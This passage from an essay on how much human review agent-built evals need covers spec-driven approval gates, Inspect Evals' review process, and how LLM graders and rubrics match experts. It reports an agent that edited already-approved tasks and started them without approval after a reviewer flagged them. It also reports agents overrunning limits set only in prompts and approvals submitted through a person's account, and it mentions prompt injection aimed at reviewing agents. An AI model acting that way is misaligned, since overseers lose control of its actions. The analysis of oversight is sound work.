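*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a workflow that begins with an interview in which the agent asks one question per message. The agent then writes a record of the decision, a specification, a plan and a list of tasks, and the user has to approve each document before the agent starts the next. A second agent reviews each document against a fixed list of defects before the user sees it. Abdo and Brom studied the records of nine pieces of work, ranging from a Fortran program to books and the paper itself.

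In the four projects with surviving review reports, the reviewing agent found problems serious enough to block approval in 15 of 20 documents on first reading, including all four specifications and all four task lists. Common problems included technical claims without a source, subjective acceptance criteria and checks that nobody could run as written. If these problems were real, the early documents contained plenty worth correcting. But nobody verified them, and the agent may have reported too many. Its instructions described "no defect found" as the usual answer, yet only five of its 111 reports gave that answer.

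The study also had no comparison group, and its authors designed the workflow and were its only users, so it cannot show that early approval led to better work. It is more informative about what happened after the approvals.

### When the agent does something else

In one project, the coordinating agent asked Abdo and Brom whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. They replied with a vague request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to a list they had already approved. The reviewing agent reported that nobody had approved the new tasks. Within two minutes, the coordinating agent edited the tasks and started them without asking Abdo and Brom. They objected when they saw the result and had to order the changes undone.

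Almost every control in this workflow was an instruction to the model it was supposed to restrain. After each group of tasks, the coordinating agent compared the changed files with those the tasks were allowed to change, and was supposed to stop if it found any undeclared changes. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped the work in only four of those cases. Most of the changes did not originate with the agent, since six came from a cloud file-syncing program and three arose mainly because the authors had requested or authorised something partway through. The workflow had no proper route for such requests.

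An eval could easily run into the same problem. The pharmacist might remark in the chat that American drug names are fine too, and the agent might change a grader she had already approved. Even an agent that tries to follow what she approved can depart from what she meant, because she approves a sentence such as "accept equivalent doses" and the agent has to turn it into code. She should see the grader's verdicts on a few answers, including "1000 mg", as well as the specification.

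Abdo and Brom suggest having ordinary software run the checks and enforce the stops, with a separate route for requests made during the work. They did not test this, but they cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which agents overran limits that appeared only in their prompts. One loop ran for 67 iterations despite a limit of 30. For an eval, software could save the approved specification and reference answers and block any run in which they have changed. An approval also has to come from the right person. Abdo and Brom cite Manji's study of a fintech startup, where 71 of 263 code changes merged under a review rule had no approvals other than those an agent had submitted through the tech lead's account.

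### Approving a plan before seeing any output

A more basic objection is that the expert approves a plan before knowing how the system behaves. LangChain's own advice gives this objection some support. In *Human judgment in the agent improvement loop*, Verma (2026) argues that nobody can know what an AI agent will do until it runs, and calls the tests written for a first version educated guesses at best.

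Google's example shows two problems that the developer could hardly have spotted in the plan. One of the ready-made judges marked the travel assistant down for using forbidden tools, but the tools were legitimate and the eval had not given the judge their descriptions. The other problem is that the plan did not specify which conversations to count, and that choice determined whether the result crossed the 20% threshold. Four failures out of all 25 conversations would be 16%, but the reported figure was 21%, which matches four out of 19. The calculation probably left out conversations in which the traveller never made a revision, which may be the right way to count.

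Microsoft's *Eval Guide*, a skill for planning evals, instead recommends writing them before the AI agent exists. It argues that writing cases forces people to state exactly what the agent should and should not do, and that defining success in advance prevents scope creep. This works for requirements that people already know, such as the rule about methotrexate, but less well for criteria that emerge or change as people read outputs (criteria drift). Google's skill could even discourage such changes, because it treats expected outputs that keep changing as a sign that the system under test is at fault, when sometimes they change because the expert has just learned what the right output is.

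Building one case at a time partly solves this problem, because after the first run the pharmacist can look at the assistant's list and the grader's verdict before she approves the next specification. But she would still see only outputs from cases the agent chose. If the assistant is already in use, the agent could show her the real traces behind each proposal so she can judge whether the agent has understood them.

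### What the proposals leave out

Husain and Shankar warn that proposals can also narrow what an expert thinks of. WIQD's manifest describes what an assistant should do, but not what can go wrong. Levert therefore tells users to add cases in which two policies conflict, a request lacks a necessary detail, the user cancels at the last moment, or a retrieved document contains malicious instructions. An expert who only approved the six generated cases could miss all of these.

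Google's skill has a similar limitation when the user does not supply a goal. Melnyk and Dai asked it to find any real failure in an assistant that handles software bugs. It found that in 14 of 15 cases the assistant had done the work correctly but had not followed an instruction to tell the user which tools it used. This was a real fault, but an agent that compares behaviour with written instructions will tend to find faults of this kind, and an unwritten rule like the pharmacist's about micrograms would be harder for it to find.

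The simplest remedy is to ask open questions before showing any proposals. The agent could ask the pharmacist which mistake would do a patient the most harm, and what she has had to correct in the past week. Abdo and Brom's workflow starts with an interview, and Google's travel example starts with the developer's own worry, but LangChain's suggested prompt has the agent recommend an ability before the user has named one. Infobip takes a similar precaution with the agent, asking practitioners to keep their opinions to themselves during research so that the agent does not anchor on them. None of these projects compared the two orders, but asking a few questions first takes little time, and the expert can still use the agent's list afterwards.

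### Fewer approvals, in better places

Three approvals for each of forty cases would mean 120 decisions, and people tire of approving things. Abdo and Brom designed their workflow around approvals, but at one point they told the agent to continue without asking at each step. LangChain's approach reduces the number of decisions by having people build a few cases with the agent and then review specifications in batches.

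Batches may also make people less selective. At the end of one project, Abdo and Brom's agent presented them with eight proposed lessons for future work, one at a time, and they rejected five. At the end of another, they approved all the proposed lessons at once. The second set may have been better, and two occasions are weak evidence. But it would be sensible to have the pharmacist decide on each specification in a batch separately, without a button that approves all ten.

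Another way to reduce approvals is to ask for them only where a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to undo. In *Adding Validation and Eval Gates to CI with WIQD*, Levert (2026) wants reviewers to approve a single policy for automatic checks before anyone sets them up, so that reviewers don't have to decide again for every change. The pharmacist could likewise approve the purpose of the eval and the rules that apply to all forty cases. She or the hospital should also have to approve any use of real patient data or of a tool that can write to live records, because nobody can reliably undo a leak or a wrong prescription. She should give final approval with the grader's verdicts in front of her, before the hospital relies on the scores. The agent can choose file formats and the layout of the environment without asking, since those are easy to change later.

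## Agents build and check the eval, and people review the finished work

If the pharmacist's approval is most useful once she can see the grader's verdicts, she might skip the earlier approvals and review only the finished eval. The coding agent would first build all forty cases, run them, look for faults and repair what it could.

### Why wait for a finished eval

The main advantage is that she would have evidence of how the grader behaves, instead of having to imagine it from a plan. Once the grader has rejected "1000 mg", she only has to notice the mistake. In Google's trip-planning example, too, the fault in the ready-made judge became visible only when the eval ran.

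Late review also saves people from reading drafts that automatic checks would discard. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write tasks for training a web-research agent, each with its own grader. Automatic checks kept only 5,934 of the initial 17,000 tasks with checkable answers. Someone reviewing every draft before those checks would have spent about two thirds of their time on tasks that were then discarded.

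A coding agent can check on its own whether a container starts, whether a file is missing and whether the reference answer passes the grader. That leaves the pharmacist with questions only she can answer, such as whether "hold the ramipril for now" takes the drug off the medication list. If she rejects a dozen transcripts as unrealistic, the agent can replace them the same afternoon.

The reviewer's time is harder to replace than the agents', so she should confirm what the score is for before she opens any cases. A misunderstanding could waste hours of her reading.

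### What machines and people check at Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals is a public collection of evals that run on Inspect, an open-source testing framework. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, helped found the collection in 2024. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains it, according to the page for the November release, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Until May 2026, the maintainers accepted code for new evals, and one of them reviewed each submission before it was added.

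A lot of checking had already happened by then. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required contributors to submit a summary of a quality review, a validity report and an analysis of traces with their code. Contributors could write these unaided, but the maintainers recommended using coding agents and spot-checking the results.

| Check | What it covers | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-runnable checks | Code quality, tests, documentation, licences | A coding agent, which summarises the faults |
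| Validity report | Whether the eval's name, data and scoring fit what it claims to measure | Usually an agent, with the contributor checking |
| Trace analysis | Why models succeeded or failed in trial runs | Usually an agent, on all the traces or a random 100 for each model |
| Manually examined checks | Some points of good practice, and the report of trial results | A person, with an agent's help on the report |
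| Final review | Quality and correctness of the code | A maintainer |

The agent-runnable checks are those that need only the code, without running the eval or knowing anything from outside the project. The validity report goes beyond these checks. If the coding agent had named the pharmacist's eval "medication safety", a reviewing agent could point out that the cases test only whether an assistant can extract a list. Validity also depends on whether the transcripts resemble real consultations, which an agent can't determine from the code.

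The trace analysis looks for misleading results. Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for coding agents, describes automatic scanners that flag failures caused by something outside the test, such as a network fault, and right answers that failed because of their format. They also flag refusals on ethical grounds and successes that came from a shortcut. A user can add scanners, and the agent then asks whether a flagged trace should cancel a success, a failure, both or neither. The pharmacist might add one for drugs listed under another name and decide that it cancels failures. An agent could write that scanner, but she should decide which results it cancels.

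The same instructions describe an error rate of 10% or less as good and 5% or less as ideal. That standard would be too loose for the hospital, because 10% of forty cases is four, and an assistant that scores 92% has failed only about three. Misleading results could account for all of those failures, or hide a similar number of others.

### The file of uncertainties

Other builders could copy one part of this workflow at almost no cost. The agent keeps a file called UNCERTAINTIES.md, where it writes down anything it is unsure about, and the maintainers encourage people to use the file when they check its work. When the agent brings an eval up to standard, it also rates its confidence that it understands each item on the checklist. What it does next depends on the rating:

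- With high confidence, it makes any necessary change and ticks the item.
- With medium confidence, it records its questions and then does its best, as it would with high confidence.
- With low confidence, it records its questions and leaves the item alone and unticked.

The agent does not have to stop working while someone answers a question, and the reviewer knows where to look first. In the transcript about "the little white one at night", the agent could note that nothing identifies the tablet. The pharmacist would then review that case before the other thirty-nine.

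She would have to open the file, though, because the checklist can show the same tick for an item the agent attempted with medium confidence as for one it was sure about.

A more serious weakness is that the file can contain only the doubts the agent has. Its ratings cover whether the agent understands an item, not whether the agent's work is correct. An agent can know exactly what a valid grader is and still write one that passes daily methotrexate, because nothing has made it doubt the frequency. A short list of uncertainties might mean that the eval is sound, or that the agent lacked the knowledge to spot the eval's problems.

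### Why the maintainers wanted people as well

Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* recommends using coding agents in "centaur" mode, in which a person and an AI combine their strengths to do better than either would alone. The maintainers base this on their experience with current agents and make no prediction about future ones.

Their rules require contributors to review and test all agent-written production code before submitting it, and a maintainer then gives the final review. An agent may open a pull request (a proposal to change a shared project's code) only as a draft, which the contributor marks as ready after going through the code. Contributors must also write their own replies to human reviewers, because the maintainers do not want to end up talking to an unlabelled AI.

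An automatic review by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes between the two. It reads the code but does not test whether the eval works, and each of its reports ends with a reminder that a human review is still necessary. It is instructed to report too many code quality problems rather than too few, because the maintainers can dismiss a minor complaint more easily than they can notice that an important one is missing. This approach suits late review in general, as long as there are not so many complaints that people stop reading them.

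Neither the contributor nor the maintainer had to be an expert in the eval's subject, because most of the evals came from published research. The guide gives priority to established evals from credible organisations. It also expects results for at least one leading model, so that maintainers can check whether the new version produces similar scores. The published paper therefore shows what the eval should measure and roughly what the scores should be. The pharmacist's eval is new, so she has no paper to compare it with and has to rely on her own knowledge.

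The maintainers' documents do not report how many faults each stage caught, so they cannot show how much the human reviews added to the automatic ones.

### When full review became too much

Human review was already scarce in 2025. Arcadia Impact's *inspect evals*, a funding request from the nonprofit then running the collection, reports that its staff had shrunk to the equivalent of 1.2 full-time posts, when it had asked for three. Arcadia Impact expected to have less than two thirds of the engineering hours it needed to answer contributors and fix bugs promptly. It had no time to check evals proactively, so organisations that used them repeated the checks themselves. Donors gave the $50,000 it requested, but the collection kept growing, from more than 90 evals in September 2025 to more than 120 the following spring.

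On 8 May 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting code for new evals. Authors now keep an eval in their own repository, and Inspect Evals lists it in a register that points to a fixed version. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two main reasons. The evals relied on outside software, and keeping them all stable in one package created conflicts. Thorough quality checks on every submission caused "unreasonable amounts of friction" and could not keep up with the number of evals.

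The remaining checks before an eval is listed are much lighter. According to Inspect Evals' user guide for the register, automatic checks confirm that the listing has the right format and that the code is public. For a new eval, Claude then reads the code to confirm that the tasks exist, that each has data and a scorer, that the description is accurate and that nothing looks malicious. Authors can appeal against Claude's objections, and a maintainer can overrule Claude. Evals no longer have to meet the guidelines on validity and scoring to be listed. The maintainers plan to publish how well each eval meets those guidelines and let users decide how much that matters to them.

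Every user of the register therefore now has to judge whether an eval is valid, which a few maintainers used to do. Laboratories that were already repeating the checks lose little, but someone who picks an eval from the list without looking into it has less protection than before. A hospital that builds its own eval has no other users to rely on, so the pharmacist is probably the only person who would check it.

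Reviewing fewer evals may also mean that checks improve more slowly. One of the agent workflows distils old pull requests and review comments into notes for later agents, so a maintainer's remark about one eval can improve the checks on many others. A project that reviews fewer evals will produce fewer such remarks.

The maintainers have since narrowed human review again, in a way that fits the case for judging evidence. According to the UK AI Security Institute's page for the November release, they now accept code changes only from contributors they have already approved. Anyone else can report a fault and upload logs of runs that demonstrate it, and the maintainers read the logs to judge how serious the fault is.

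### Two gates for every case

Full review is still possible for a benchmark of moderate size. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu et al., 2026) describes 120 tasks that test whether AI agents improve with experience, each made up of five professional assignments that build on one another. More than 50 professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, using real files, so here the agent reviews what people wrote.

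The review agent follows instructions that the development team wrote and refined over several rounds. It looks for leaked answers, inauthentic input files and criteria that nobody could verify. It also attempts each task through the same interface as the systems under test. It then gives one of five verdicts, from Strong Accept to Reject, with suggestions for revision. The author revises the task until the agent accepts it.

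Two randomly assigned people then review the whole task independently, and it returns to the author if either rejects it. Random assignment prevents authors from choosing lenient reviewers, and a defect gets through only if both reviewers miss it or let it pass. A second reviewer would also let the pharmacist apply Anthropic's test for ambiguous cases, which requires two experts.

This review takes a lot of work, because two people have to go through all of a task's material, which averages about 134 criteria and 200 input files. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many tasks people rejected after the agent had accepted them, so it's unclear whether the human review found many problems or mostly confirmed the agent's decisions.

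### Inspecting a sample

About 8,000 of QUEST's tasks passed the automatic checks, too many for a small team to review in this way. Xie and colleagues had people inspect samples instead, much as Benchmark Factory did.

Four graduate students in computer science first examined the grading scripts for 50 tasks and found two that did not run properly and six that applied the criteria incorrectly. Some scripts added requirements that were not in the task. Others checked only an answer's wording, not whether it was true, or failed to mark an answer down when it cited no sources.

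A larger audit covered the final training data. Ten people inspected 100 objective tasks, which have checkable answers, and five inspected 100 open-ended tasks, which ask for a report. The inspectors first practised on shared examples and agreed with one another more than 95% of the time.

| What the inspectors checked | Objective tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The question or task is clear and suitable | 99% | 98% |
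| The criteria are valid and relevant | 99% | 96% |
| The grader follows the criteria and the task | 97% | Not checked separately |
| The answer kept for training is good | 100% | 98% |

One faulty criterion counted as a defect in both the criteria and the grader, so at most four of the 100 objective tasks had any defect. In a separate check, 108 of the graders' 110 verdicts matched people's. In the other two, the grader accepted a wrong answer.

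These are good results, and the inspection took a lot of work. The largest objective tasks had more than 100 criteria and over 2,000 lines of grader code, and each took more than an hour to inspect. But a sample of 100 still leaves some doubt about the thousands of tasks that nobody inspected.

The way the team chose the tasks also makes the result look better. The inspectors saw only tasks for which another model had produced an answer that the grader passed, and in the objective set that answer had to earn full marks. This filter removes most impossible tasks and most graders that reject every right answer. The earlier check of 50 scripts did not use the filter, and Xie and colleagues attribute the higher pass rate in the later check to it. They set aside 864 objective tasks that the model had never solved, to use in a later stage of training. The audit did not cover these tasks, and Shi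 and colleagues found that unsolved tasks are the most likely to be broken.

A high pass rate is also weak evidence that the tasks are the right ones. QUEST's models wrote the criteria for an objective task first and derived the question from them, so Xie and colleagues treat the criteria as the definition of the task's purpose. Their inspectors could establish that the question, criteria and grader were consistent with one another. The pharmacist's forty cases could pass the same inspection even if every one mistakenly required the answer to include all the medicines mentioned, because a clear question, matching criteria and a grader that applies them correctly can all be based on the same misunderstanding.

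The hospital should also hold its eval to a higher standard than QUEST's training tasks required. A few bad tasks among 8,000 probably do little harm, but four bad cases out of forty could decide whether staff copy the assistant's lists into patients' records. The pharmacist can read all forty cases, though she might read only a sample once the agent writes four hundred.

### The argument for ending human review

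*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) goes further and argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review of software unnecessary. It is a position paper that draws on existing research and contains no new experiment. Its argument has three premises.

*Agents can serve every purpose of code review.* Teams review code to find defects, enforce a common style, spread knowledge and keep colleagues aware of changes. Monperrus cites a Microsoft study which concluded that human reviews mostly do not find deep bugs. A person reads the changed lines, while an agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history, then write and test a fix. It can also explain the change to the rest of the team.

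*Having agents write code and people review it does not work.* Agent-written code looks plausible even when it is wrong, and checking it properly is so laborious that people approve it because the tests pass. Agents also write code faster than people can read it, so the review queue grows, and reviewers under pressure become less careful.

*Human review now takes more time than it is worth.* Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on it, and authors often wait more than a day for a response. As agents catch more of the defects, each human comment adds less but takes as long as before.

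Monperrus answers several objections. He would require several independent agents to agree, since one agent might miss an unusual defect and approve the code. He would have specialised models handle security, since the reviewing agent might share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. Someone could also hide instructions in the code to manipulate the reviewing agent, and he concedes that nobody has a complete defence against this. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

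The reply is that when nobody reads the code, people can catch and correct only the errors that show up in the results, and many never do. An agent that keeps fixing whatever its tests and LLM judges flag will leave the errors they miss. For example, a test may confirm that data flows through a program correctly while the program calculates the wrong score. The agent may also find ways to pass the judge's checks without meeting the requirement.

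People also introduce bias, because they investigate disappointing results and accept welcome ones. For example, people found the faults in CORE-Bench's grader after a low score. They might have taken much longer to examine a grader that erred in the model's favour. On this view, improving code based on its results isn't enough unless someone also understands how the code produced them.

The Microsoft study suggests that understanding the code is no guarantee either. People can do without that understanding where a reliable independent check exists. In mathematics, for example, a proof-checking program can confirm an AI's proof even if no one has followed every step. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a trustworthy check exists outside the work itself.

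### Whether the argument carries over to evals

For software, tests and evals often provide that outside check. Monperrus's evidence includes the rapid rise in agents' scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. Those scores are evidence of ability only if the tasks and graders are sound. An eval has no further test to check that it measures the right thing, so if agents write, review and approve it, their shared assumptions may go unchallenged.

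The premise that agents can do everything review is for holds partly for evals. Agents can check that an eval runs, look for leaked answers and compare a grader with its written criteria, with varying accuracy. But review also spreads knowledge. An agent can do this in a software team by explaining the code to people, whereas in the pharmacist's eval, the agent needs to learn what she knows. She often becomes aware of a rule she uses when she sees a wrong answer, so if an agent reviewed the answers for her, she would miss that chance to state the rule.

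Monperrus's warning about careless approval applies at least as strongly to evals. Hardly anyone is likely to read 2,000 lines of grader code carefully, and reviewers may approve forty tidy transcripts just as carelessly, though experiments would have to test this. The pharmacist can instead mark ten of the assistant's lists without seeing the grader's verdicts, then compare her marks with them. This makes careless approval harder because she has to commit to an answer first.

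The volume of material to review is a problem for a collection of more than 120 evals or a set of 8,000 training tasks, and both projects responded by reducing what people had to read. It is much less of a problem for one product eval with 20 to 50 cases.

The effort of human review is easier to justify for evals than for software. Users will often notice when a program misbehaves, but a faulty eval goes on producing plausible scores, and each one may lead to a bad decision. Human comments about an eval's purpose also remain just as useful when agents examine more files. An agent can read every file in the pharmacist's eval without finding the rule about micrograms, because nobody has written it there.

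For the same reason, adding more reviewing agents helps less than it would with code. Five agents may well catch a bug that one missed, but they will all approve a grader that conflicts with the hospital's rule if none of them has that rule to check against. They are also more likely to miss the same problems, because the same family of models may have written the cases, built the grader, reviewed both and powered the assistant under test.

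Monperrus allows for this when he says that a person should still review changes that depend on "requirements that no agent has been given access to". A new product eval has many such requirements. Their number should fall as the pharmacist writes down her rules, and agents can then check later cases against those rules without her. She would still be needed when the hospital adds a new kind of consultation or a new use for the lists, since the written rules may not cover it.

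The hospital does eventually get an outside test of its eval. If staff start copying the lists into patients' records and keep having to correct them, the 92% was wrong or measured the wrong thing. But that evidence comes only after the hospital has made the decision the eval was supposed to inform, and some errors may already have reached patients.

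## How well machine-written criteria, graders and audits match experts

Staff corrections will eventually test the hospital's eval, but before relying on the score, the hospital can get some assurance by comparing the coding agent's work with the pharmacist's judgement. The more closely the two match, the later she can review the eval and the less reviewing she has to do. An agent may match her well on one part of the eval and badly on another, so the criteria, the graders and the search for defects need separate comparisons.

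### Criteria written by a model

A fair test of machine-written criteria changes only the rubric and keeps the outputs and the judge the same. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes one such experiment. Language models judged 1,147 pairs of responses that researchers had chosen because they were hard to compare. Replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised the judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The models could evidently apply good criteria that they had failed to write. The gain would probably be smaller for easier comparisons.

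According to the survey, the gap arises because model-written rubrics focus on surface features such as format and length. They tend to omit requirements that a task implies but doesn't state, such as the feasibility or safety of a plan. Giving the models more computing time did not close the gap. For the pharmacist's lists, an agent might require valid JSON, a unit after every number and no repeated entries, but not require the list to leave out a drug the doctor has just stopped.

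Poor criteria can be worse than none. On JudgeBench, a test of LLM judges, GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with rubrics that a model had generated by a simple method. One likely reason is that a rubric directs the judge's attention, so a judge checking units may overlook a discontinued drug it would otherwise have noticed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might cope better with a bad rubric or might follow it more closely.

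Rubrics also vary by model. In GER-Eval, another study in the survey, each model's rubrics were consistent with one another but differed greatly from those of other models. If the pharmacist reviews one agent's criteria, she sees only what that model tends to include. She could ask a second model for its own list and start with the criteria that appear on only one list, although both lists may omit the same hospital rule. A tool called RIFT can also help by checking rubrics for eight types of failure. Its best automatic checks reached an F1 score of 0.86 against experts' annotations. F1 is high only when a checker finds most of the real failures and raises few false alarms.

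Rubrics have limits no matter who writes them. Chen and colleagues cite JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks in which the ranking from rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the correct ranking (1 is a perfect match), while comparing pieces of work two at a time gave 0.91. Another study in their survey compared rubric scores with business conversion rates and found that some criteria predicted the rates well and others hardly at all. Experts may agree perfectly on whether an output meets a criterion even if that criterion makes no difference to the result. The hospital can look for such criteria by checking which ones don't coincide with staff corrections, though it should keep any that guard against a rare but serious error.

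### Whether the judge looks at the output

Even a good rubric is useful only if the judge applies it to the output. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) collected an LLM judge's pass-or-fail verdicts on answers to health questions and research queries. They then trained a small classifier to predict each verdict from the text of the criterion alone. The classifier did better than chance, scoring above 0.5 on standard measures, and in some cases above 0.8, after adjustment for one verdict being more common than the other.

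The wording of a criterion would help to predict even a perfect judge's verdicts, because almost any answer will meet a criterion such as "names the drug" and few will meet "lists every interaction". That result therefore doesn't prove that the judge was at fault, so Bagaria and colleagues ran two more tests. In one, a language model wrote two answers to the same question, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the other, a model reversed the meaning of the criterion while the answer stayed the same. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

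These figures are alarming, but the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Another small model wrote the altered answers and criteria, so some pairs may not have been true opposites. Bagaria and colleagues argue that the problem is not a lack of model capacity, but that is hard to establish with a single judge. Their results show that having people write the criteria doesn't prevent the problem, because clinicians had written the health criteria. The test is also easy to copy. The coding agent could take a list that the pharmacist has approved, change one dose and check that the grader fails the changed list.

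### What a grader's errors do to the score

The pharmacist can measure the grader directly by marking some lists herself and comparing her verdicts with the grader's. She can then calculate the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of good lists that the grader passes, and the true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of bad lists that it fails. A useless grader can still have high overall accuracy. If 92 of 100 lists are good, a grader that passes everything will agree with her 92% of the time, but its TNR will be zero.

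She can also use the two rates to correct the score. Let p be the share of lists that are really good. The grader passes some good lists and, by mistake, some bad ones, so the pass rate it reports is:

observed pass rate = TPR × p + (1 − TNR) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected pass rate:

p = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the grader passes 95% of good lists (a TPR of 0.95), fails 60% of bad ones (a TNR of 0.60), and reports that 80% of lists passed. The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55, or 73%. In a set of 110 lists, 80 of them good, the grader would pass 76 good lists and 12 bad ones, so it would report 88 passes instead of 80.

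| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good lists | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Bad lists | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 88 | 22 | 110 |

The grader passed 88 of the 110 lists (80%), but only 80 of the 110 were good (73%). The correction recovers the true number of good lists but doesn't identify the 12 bad lists that passed.

The corrected figure is only as reliable as the two rates. If the pharmacist has marked ten bad lists and the grader failed six of them, her estimate of the TNR is 60%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. The corrected pass rate would then be between about 43% and 81%. The rates may also change when the hospital switches to a new model, because the new model will make different mistakes.

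### How well LLM judges agree with people

Many studies report Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people each passed 90% of lists at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

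*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark made from real work requests to coding agents. Two developers independently scored 56 pieces of software as 0, 1 or 2 on each of 11 criteria to calibrate the benchmark's LLM judge. A third developer then examined the software, read both sets of scores and reasons, and set a reference score. The judge started with the same rubric as the developers, but its scores did not match the reference well enough, so the team rewrote its instructions over several rounds.

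The judge agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time on whether the work was usable on a given criterion (any score above 0), and the two developers averaged 92.9%. On exact scores the judge did much worse, with a kappa of 0.17 against the developers' 0.54. That comparison favours the developers, because the person who set the reference had seen their scores. In direct comparisons, without the reference, the developers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.34, and the judge agreed with them at an average of 0.14. The gap varied greatly by criterion.

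| Criterion | Kappa between the two developers | Average kappa between the judge and each developer |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| The interface works well | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Use of time and memory | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| Architecture | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| The requested features are there | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| The code is readable | 0.00 | −0.03 |

The judge did about as well as a person on architecture. On readability, the developers agreed with one another no better than chance, so there was no consistent human view to compare it with. The most worrying result was on whether the program runs, where the developers agreed fairly well with one another but the judge did not agree well with them. The team had also refined the judge's instructions against this same human reference, which should have made its results look better.

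Shi, Jie and colleagues conclude that the judge can partly replace human scoring. The 93% figure gives that only modest support, because if most of the software was usable, a judge that never gave a 0 would also have scored well. As further evidence, they report that when AI models revised their software using feedback based on the judge's scores, their average score rose by ten points, more than when the models simply tried again. But the same kind of judge, using the same rubric, scored both versions, so some of the gain may come from models fitting their software to what the judge rewards. Checks in a web browser did confirm that some of the repairs were real.

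Graders match people's verdicts much better when the criteria are checkable facts. In QUEST, they almost always agreed with people on such criteria. Most of the pharmacist's criteria are checkable facts, such as whether a dose is correct. She should be more wary of a grader's verdict on whether a list preserves the meaning of "only if the pain gets bad".

### When experts disagree with one another

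In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026), two people and an LLM judge each accepted or rejected the same 60 answers from a marketing assistant, without seeing the verdicts of the assistant's automatic checks.

| Pair | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 and Person 2 | 83% | 0.36 |
| Judge and Person 1 | 80% | 0.44 |
| Judge and Person 2 | 73% | 0.15 |

The judge would have seemed reasonably good if compared only with Person 1, but poor if compared only with Person 2. Measured by kappa, it agreed with Person 1 more than Person 2 did. The reason can be worked out from the published figures. Person 1 accepted 48 of the answers, Person 2 accepted 54, and the judge was the strictest, accepting 44. Of the 14 answers that at least one person rejected, both rejected only four.

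The judge's error rates depend on whose verdicts count as correct. It rejected eight of the 12 answers that Person 1 rejected, a true negative rate of 67%, but only three of the six that Person 2 rejected, a rate of 50%. Correcting the judge's pass rate gives 80% with Person 1's verdicts and 90% with Person 2's, which are the rates at which each person accepted answers. The correction can remove the judge's errors, but it can't show which person was right. The sample is small and comes from one product, so the exact figures matter less than how much they differ between the two people.

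"Matching experts" can therefore mean several things. A common standard is that the judge should disagree with experts no more than they disagree with one another. This is easy to meet when the experts often disagree, and a judge that scored at random would have met it for readability in *Trace2Eval*. A team can instead have someone settle the disagreements, as the third developer did in that study, or give one person the final say, as Husain and Shankar recommend. Either choice gives the judge a single set of decisions to match, but a judge that matches them will repeat that person's mistakes.

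It also helps to ask why the experts disagree. If two pharmacists differ over whether "hold the ramipril for now" takes the drug off the list, the hospital probably lacks a rule. It should set one before measuring the grader, because no grader can match both pharmacists. If they differ because one missed a dose in a long transcript, they only need to reread it.

### Agents that look for defects in evals

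An agent that cannot write the right criteria may still be good at finding faults. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used agents to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. One agent gathers each task's files. A second looks for conflicts among the instruction, the environment, the grader and any reference answer. For each defect, it reports the severity, the file containing the evidence and a suggested fix.

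The audit found major defects, which make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks, and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Major defects affected 13.2% of tasks in mathematics and 41.5% in medicine. Wang and colleagues attribute such differences to complicated grading and unstated assumptions. The auditor may also raise more false alarms in fields where it lacks specialist knowledge.

The audit fully identified 14 of the 21 defects that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently repaired, and partly identified three more. On two science benchmarks with known defects, it fully identified 15 of 24 defects in one and 10 of 12 in the other. People also reviewed 56 of the major defects it had reported in 12 leading benchmarks, and judged 73% of the reports fully correct and 91% at least partly correct.

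Suppose nine of the pharmacist's forty cases have serious defects. At roughly those rates, the auditor would flag eight cases for her to inspect, including two false alarms, and miss three defective cases among the other 32. It could miss more than three, because a comparison with known defects leaves out any that both people and the auditor missed. The study also excluded benchmarks with subjective grading, so its results apply better to her rules about doses than to judgements of tone or clarity.

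The auditor flagged major defects in more tasks when it could also read traces of AI systems attempting them. Without traces, it caught on average only about half of the major defects it found with them. People reviewed 25 of the reports made with traces for one programming benchmark and judged 92% fully correct. The coding agent should therefore run the pharmacist's assistant on the cases before another agent audits them.

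### Bad work that passes

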